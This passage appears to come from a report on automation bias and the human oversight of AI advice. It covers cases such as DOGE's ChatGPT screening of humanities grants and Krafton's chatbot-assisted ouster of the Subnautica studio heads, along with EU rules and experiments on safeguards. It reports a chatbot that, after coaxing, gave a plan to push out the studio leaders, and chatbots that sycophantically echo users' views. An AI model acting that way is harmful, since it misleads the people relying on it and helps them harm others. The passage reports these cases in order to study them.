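The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred several people to other authorities for possible action. The government repaid more than A$700 million. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Robodebt's victims got a clearer account of which individuals were at fault than the Dutch families did, perhaps because a written legal warning leaves a record of who received it.

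### Grants for the humanities

In the other two cases, people who wanted a particular result used ChatGPT to help them reach it. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and their lawyers took sworn testimony from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

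One staff member testified that he put short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. The prompt asked for a yes or no with a very brief explanation, and did not define DEI. The answers went into a spreadsheet that DOGE staff used when deciding what to cancel. The agency's acting chairman had formal authority over the grants, and his name was on the termination letters.

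The staff could have read the applications or asked the agency's specialists, who had already assessed them. President Trump had already ordered agencies to end DEI spending, so it would be misleading to say that ChatGPT persuaded anybody to oppose DEI. The staff delegated to it the search for grants that fitted the order, and the words "at all" in their prompt were so broad that a history of almost any minority could qualify.

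The testimony shows how staff used ChatGPT, but not whether they believed its answers or only wanted a reason to record. It also doesn't show how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. If the agency meant to cancel nearly everything, a "no" from ChatGPT would have saved few projects. In an early ruling in July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon found that the writers were likely to prove that the government had violated their freedom of speech. The plaintiffs sued the government, which could not transfer its legal duties to a chatbot.

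### Krafton and the makers of Subnautica

The South Korean company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the video game *Subnautica*, for $500 million in 2021. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. Krafton also agreed to leave the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, and to dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

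The contract gave Krafton a motive to interfere before anyone consulted a chatbot. Krafton had to pay $3.12 for every dollar of revenue the studio earned above $69.8 million during the contract period, up to a limit of $250 million. The payment would reach that limit at a revenue of about $150 million. By 2025 the studio's forecasts for *Subnautica 2* were high enough to trigger the payment.

Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted an AI chatbot to devise a takeover. Eastern Eye's *Court finds Krafton used ChatGPT to remove studio heads* reports that his lawyers had already warned him that firing the studio's leaders would risk a lawsuit. ChatGPT first answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", but "after some coaxing", according to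 DarrowEverett's *From Chatbot to Chancery*, it gave him a plan. Under the plan, a task force called Project X would seek a new deal or take over the studio, and Krafton would control the game's publishing rights and prepare a legal defence.

Krafton formed the task force, locked the studio out of its publishing platform and dismissed the three leaders. Will wrote that over the next month the company "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", according to Eastern Eye. Krafton first said that the leaders had wanted to release the game before it was ready. In court, it instead claimed that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three leaders had downloaded company data. Will rejected the new reasons as pretexts. She ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment.

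This case is a poor example of automation bias because Kim rejected the cautious first answer, which agreed with the human warning, and used the later ones that served his purpose. That resembles selective adherence and repeated asking, except that his questions were more about how to get what he wanted than about what was true. His colleagues on Project X could have checked the plan against the contract, which listed the permitted grounds for dismissal.

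Consulting ChatGPT did little to protect Kim. Krafton did not cite ChatGPT's advice to defend the dismissals, and the conversations became evidence of his motive. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant logs, according to DarrowEverett. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* reports that the ruling also noted company officers' duty to exercise independent human judgement. But Krafton lost because it had broken a contract, and it would have broken the same contract if the plan had come from a human consultant.

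The findings rest on a three-day trial with eight live witnesses and more than 1,500 exhibits, so they are far better supported than anything known about the Chinese ship. They do not establish whether Kim would have tried a takeover without ChatGPT. The parties settled in July 2026. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that the studio's developers will receive much larger bonuses and that Gill, whom the court had reinstated, has stepped down again.

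## Tests of safeguards and the rules that rely on human review

In most of these cases, somebody had the authority to stop the mistake. Many laws nevertheless rely on such a person to protect the public from a faulty system. This means assuming that a reviewer can recognise wrong advice, has time to look for it and feels responsible for doing so. Experimenters have tested several ways to make these assumptions more realistic, with mixed results.

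### What the EU's AI Act expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses in medicine, policing, the courts and public benefits. Under *Article 14* of the Act, a supplier must design its system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

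This duty doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it places the duty to address this bias on the supplier. The supplier controls the software and the instructions, but the hospital or agency that uses the system controls the workload, the training and the time for each case. A separate article requires users of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention automation bias, but they think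 it implies a duty to address it. They also worry that suppliers will comply by adding a warning to the manual, so they want courts to ask whether the measures work.

A court would find automation bias hard to establish. One wrong approval can't prove it, since careful people also make mistakes, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records, such as logs of how long a reviewer spent on each decision.

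People will sometimes also disagree about whether a decision was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from Langer and colleagues, a supplier promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A reviewer who accepts this result may be deferring to the software, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

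Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a supplier could comply with a design that encourages people to reject advice, including good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted more human error in order to keep people in charge. Some of those errors would harm patients and benefit claimants.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of false matches and they work independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer always accepts the first's decision, the pair will still miss 20 per cent. Separate review is therefore important, especially since adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error in Skitka's flight simulator. National or EU law can waive the requirement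 for police and border authorities, whose false matches can lead to arrest or deportation.

### Scores that decide the outcome

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision.

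The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a bad score. She asked SCHUFA for her data, but it refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case pointed out that this left a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA did not count as the decision-maker and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

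The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a "determining role" in granting credit (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). An employee's signature is therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling also makes the company that understands the score answerable for it, which helps to close what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an accountability gap.

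A score's determining role is hard to measure because a loan officer can agree with a score that did not influence the decision, as the Wisconsin judge often did. A bank could produce better evidence by having its officers record a decision before they see the score, and then counting how many decisions they change afterward.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

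### Military rules

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Because the directive governs weapons, software that only recommends targets to planners, as Maven does, falls largely outside it.

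A 2023 political declaration on military AI, led by the United States, calls on states to train people who use these systems or approve their use, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. Delegates to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have also discussed automation bias but haven't agreed on a binding rule.

People with the authority and training to overrule a system may still follow it when it is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

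### Whether the rules make matters worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

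One reply is that reviewers do catch errors in some workplaces. The Wisconsin judge made fewer mistakes than following the score's recommendations would have caused, and hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have protected some families from a computer fault. Removing these reviewers because others fail elsewhere would do harm. The AI Act also treats oversight as one requirement among several, so a supplier can't use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system.

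Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his proposal as a move from human to institutional oversight, with democratic review and approval. The examples from Wisconsin and Allegheny County support his call for evidence, because nobody could have known that those reviewers were useful without studying them. However, an agency often can't measure how well reviewers work until it has used the system for some time. A trial like Wisconsin's, in which people made half of the decisions without the algorithm's advice, would reduce that problem.

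### Deciding before seeing the advice

A safeguard can reduce deference to wrong advice, reduce the use of advice to confirm an existing preference, or help people keep a sense of responsibility. Most experiments have measured only the first effect, and a safeguard that reduces wrong deference can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose a reader's initial answers differ from an AI system's on 120 of 400 cases, and the AI is right on 90 of those 120. If the reader has been following the AI every time, a safeguard that leads them to reject half of its 30 wrong answers gains 15 correct ones. The gain disappears if the safeguard also leads them to reject 15 of the 90 right answers, or one in six.

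The best-known successful test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti (2025) describe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, their review of 35 studies. In the experiment, 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some received the AI's recommendation with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. Others had to ask for the recommendation, wait for it, or make their own choice first. These three "cognitive forcing functions" are designed to make people think before they accept advice.

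When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function followed it significantly less often than people who only received an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. The two groups did about equally well when the AI was right. A safeguard should have this effect, because general distrust of the AI would have lowered performance on correct recommendations too.

Participants found the forcing functions more demanding than the simpler designs, which they trusted more and preferred. A hospital that lets its doctors choose their preferred interface may therefore get the one that protects patients least. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, and these people may need less help than others.

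Later experiments varied whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had 240 people judge whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own opinion were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first made the doctors more accurate, but also more influenced by its wrong answers. The better order would therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

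Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is a less convincing remedy for confirmation bias. In Cabitza's experiments, doctors who had answered first sometimes stuck to their answer when the AI disagreed, and trusted the AI too much when it agreed. A commander who writes "rockets" before consulting a system forms her opinion independently, but she may also become more reluctant to change it.

The time people have also affects how much they rely on AI advice. Cao and colleagues (2023) had 40 people inspect a problem, see an AI's suggestion and then make a final decision. Giving them less time for the final decision increased the AI's influence, while giving them longer to study the problem beforehand made them rely more on their own judgement. Both effects were weaker in a spatial reasoning task than in an estimating task. An agency that makes reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice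 may get little benefit from doing so if it gives them only a few seconds to decide.

Recording a first decision could also help an inquiry establish who contributed what. It wouldn't necessarily make reviewers feel more responsible, and these experiments measured accuracy and reliance, not feelings of responsibility. The record could encourage defensive decisions, because a lawyer could use it against a radiologist who changed a correct diagnosis after seeing incorrect AI advice.

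### Explanations

Under Article 14, overseers should interpret a system's output correctly, and explanations seem an obvious way to help them. The table shows results from five of the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed.

| Task | Participants | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 92 | Heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to cause over-diagnosis when it was wrong |
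| Choosing antidepressants | 220 | Simple explanations with little information misled people most when the AI was wrong |
| Screening chemotherapy prescriptions | 41 | Offering different types of explanation did not significantly help people to detect wrong recommendations |
| Selecting job candidates | 1,403 | Complex explanations took more mental effort and were harder to process |
| Solving mazes | 731 | Explanations could reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation easy to use |

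An explanation may help only when it makes the advice easier to check, which would make these results less contradictory than they look. Anyone can follow a suggested route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. A heatmap on a mammogram shows which area influenced the system, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that area contains a tumour, and may neglect the rest of the image. Detail that the reader can't use to find a mistake only takes up time or makes the system look thorough.

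A review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, on average, on how well people and AI performed together. That average combines explanations that help people check the AI's advice with explanations that only persuade them to accept it. A language model's fluent reasons often only persuade. An analyst would get more help from a link to the photograph of the baker's vans than from another paragraph about night deliveries.

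There is little evidence that explanations reduce people's tendency to favor advice that confirms their own judgment. The Dutch police officers did not trust unexpected recommendations more when given a reason for them. Explanations may also weaken human responsibility. Matschak and colleagues found that people who considered a system more transparent held it more responsible, although this result is a correlation.

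### Warnings and training

A warning costs almost nothing and is the measure most likely to satisfy a duty to make people aware of a bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common, a task that people in an earlier study had done well without help. The AI made systematic errors, either always missing the disease or always finding it where it was absent.

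In the first experiment, 175 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, told another that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and gave a third no figure. The error figure reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions more than the accuracy figure did, although the two are equivalent. In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped.

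The 25 unaided samples tested whether people had picked up the AI's errors. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. The warnings also reduced this habit, which is a serious risk for human review because a reviewer who has learned to make the system's mistakes can no longer catch them.

A third experiment added a group who received the warning but no AI. People who had both still made more errors than this group, so the warning gave only partial protection. The task also favours warnings, because when people can do the work better than the AI, anything that makes them ignore it will improve their results. The same message could do harm in a clinic where the AI is usually more accurate than the doctor. In earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute describe, people accepted fewer recommendations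 after seeing any accuracy figure, and it made no difference whether the figure emphasised success or failure.

In one study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI system. Those who had learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether people first saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses. People who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors caused by over-reliance, but they underestimated what the system could do. Showing people a system's failures can therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

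Some evidence suggests that training in the subject itself helps people resist wrong advice. In a loan experiment with 40 students, Dikmen and Burns (2022) found that participants relied less on wrong predictions when they were given relevant financial knowledge. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors, those with special training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations about wounds, although people who choose such training may differ in other ways. People who know about automation bias have a reason to look for errors, but they also need a way to find them, such as knowledge of wounds. General training can still leave many errors, as it did among the physicians in Pakistan who took a 20-hour course on language models.

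Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave 160 students feedback meant to adjust their trust in a system that recommended how to manage uncrewed vehicles, but it didn't help them recognise wrong advice. We can learn little from this research about people's tendency to accept advice that confirms what they already want to believe. A warning that AI makes mistakes could even give people an excuse to reject unwelcome advice, since the commander who wants to hear "rockets" can remember the warning only when the system answers "flour".

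### Making people answerable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors when they expect to justify their performance. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect computer aid, and the researchers told some of them they would have to account for particular aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

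Accountability didn't work in every study. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable and found no significant difference, perhaps because professional pilots already feel answerable for how they fly. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Romeo and Conti's conclusion that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy is too strong, because their review includes only studies published since 2015 and so leaves out the experiment with students. Reminding people that they are responsible is also weaker than telling them that they will have to defend their decisions to someone.

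Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research found that people think most self-critically when they expect to answer to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know and who cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to adopt it. Accountability may therefore worsen confirmation bias in an analyst who reports to a commander known to want a strike.

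Holding people accountable for following a procedure can also make them defer more. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, so the easiest way to comply was to agree. A procedure could instead require a reason for every decision, or for a random sample of the decisions that follow the recommendation. The reason would have to be about the case, such as what the photograph showed, because "the system recommended it" could justify accepting any recommendation. Reviewers might still use stock phrases.

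Making reviewers answerable for accuracy avoids stock phrases, but in many jobs nobody learns the right answer for months, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. A hospital could deal with this by occasionally inserting into reviewers' work old cases with known answers, some with wrong advice attached, and discussing the results with staff. Airport security similarly tests screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of bags. The hospital's tests would directly measure how often staff follow wrong advice, but staff would have to trust the hospital not to use the results to assign blame.

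### Changing the advice

The remaining safeguards change the information the system gives people. One is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. In the experiment with Wikipedia statements, this led people to put more effort into the uncertain cases, but they checked the AI's confident mistakes least. Since participants would have done better to copy the AI when it was confident, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend letting it decide those cases and leaving the uncertain ones to people. Article 22 of the GDPR could prevent the AI from deciding the confident cases alone when the decisions are about loans or benefits.

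A system can also give less direct advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias with aids that recommend a specific action than with those that only support people's analysis. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early experiment in which pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. Kupfer's participants checked less when the hiring software combined its ratings of each candidate into a single score, although their decisions were no worse.

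Jovchevski and colleagues favour adding "epistemic friction". They propose "reflection machines", which question people about their reasons for a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the system's output in a particular case. A defeater for the loan officer they imagine would be a note that the system had seen few applicants with irregular incomes. This is more useful than a general warning because he learns when to be careful. However, their paper is a philosophical argument, not a test of these proposals. The developer also has to know about a weakness before the system can display a note about it.

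The most direct way to keep a chatbot from confirming what users already think is to have it argue against their preference. In Rathje's experiments, a chatbot that challenged people's political opinions made them less certain of those opinions, but it was unpopular. A chatbot that always argues the other side also misleads people who were right to begin with. It might be better to instruct the chatbot to give the best evidence on both sides before any conclusion, though someone would still have to test whether an analyst who favours one answer reads the evidence on both sides.

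Withholding an analyst's suspicion from the model removes the need to argue and keeps the model from echoing her, so its agreement is better evidence that she is right. An organisation could have someone who doesn't know her suspicion write the question. This safeguard is incomplete, because the choice of files can reveal the suspicion even when the question is neutral, and nothing stops the analyst from asking again.

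Developers have published rules on some of these points. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a section against sycophancy. Under the 2025 version, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words an objective question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. The document also calls for models to express uncertainty where it matters. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to avoid sycophancy and flattery, to be honest about how confident they are, and not to encourage reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

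Cheng's and Rathje's groups compared chatbots that supported people with chatbots that criticised or challenged them. In these documents, the developers instead want a model that agrees when the user is right and disagrees when the user is wrong. To test that, researchers would have to give professionals cases with known answers, record their first opinions, and compare an ordinary model with one that follows the rules closely. The same experiment could measure both deference to wrong advice and confirmation of wrong first opinions, and researchers could add questions about responsibility with little extra work.

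The developers' rules also concern the person using the chatbot. The officials who nearly intercepted the Chinese ship never saw the conversation, so an honest statement of uncertainty from the chatbot would have helped them only if the analyst had passed it on. An agency could require every report to state which parts came from AI, what the analyst asked and how many times. A commander who learned that the chatbot had agreed only on the third attempt would know to give its agreement much less weight.
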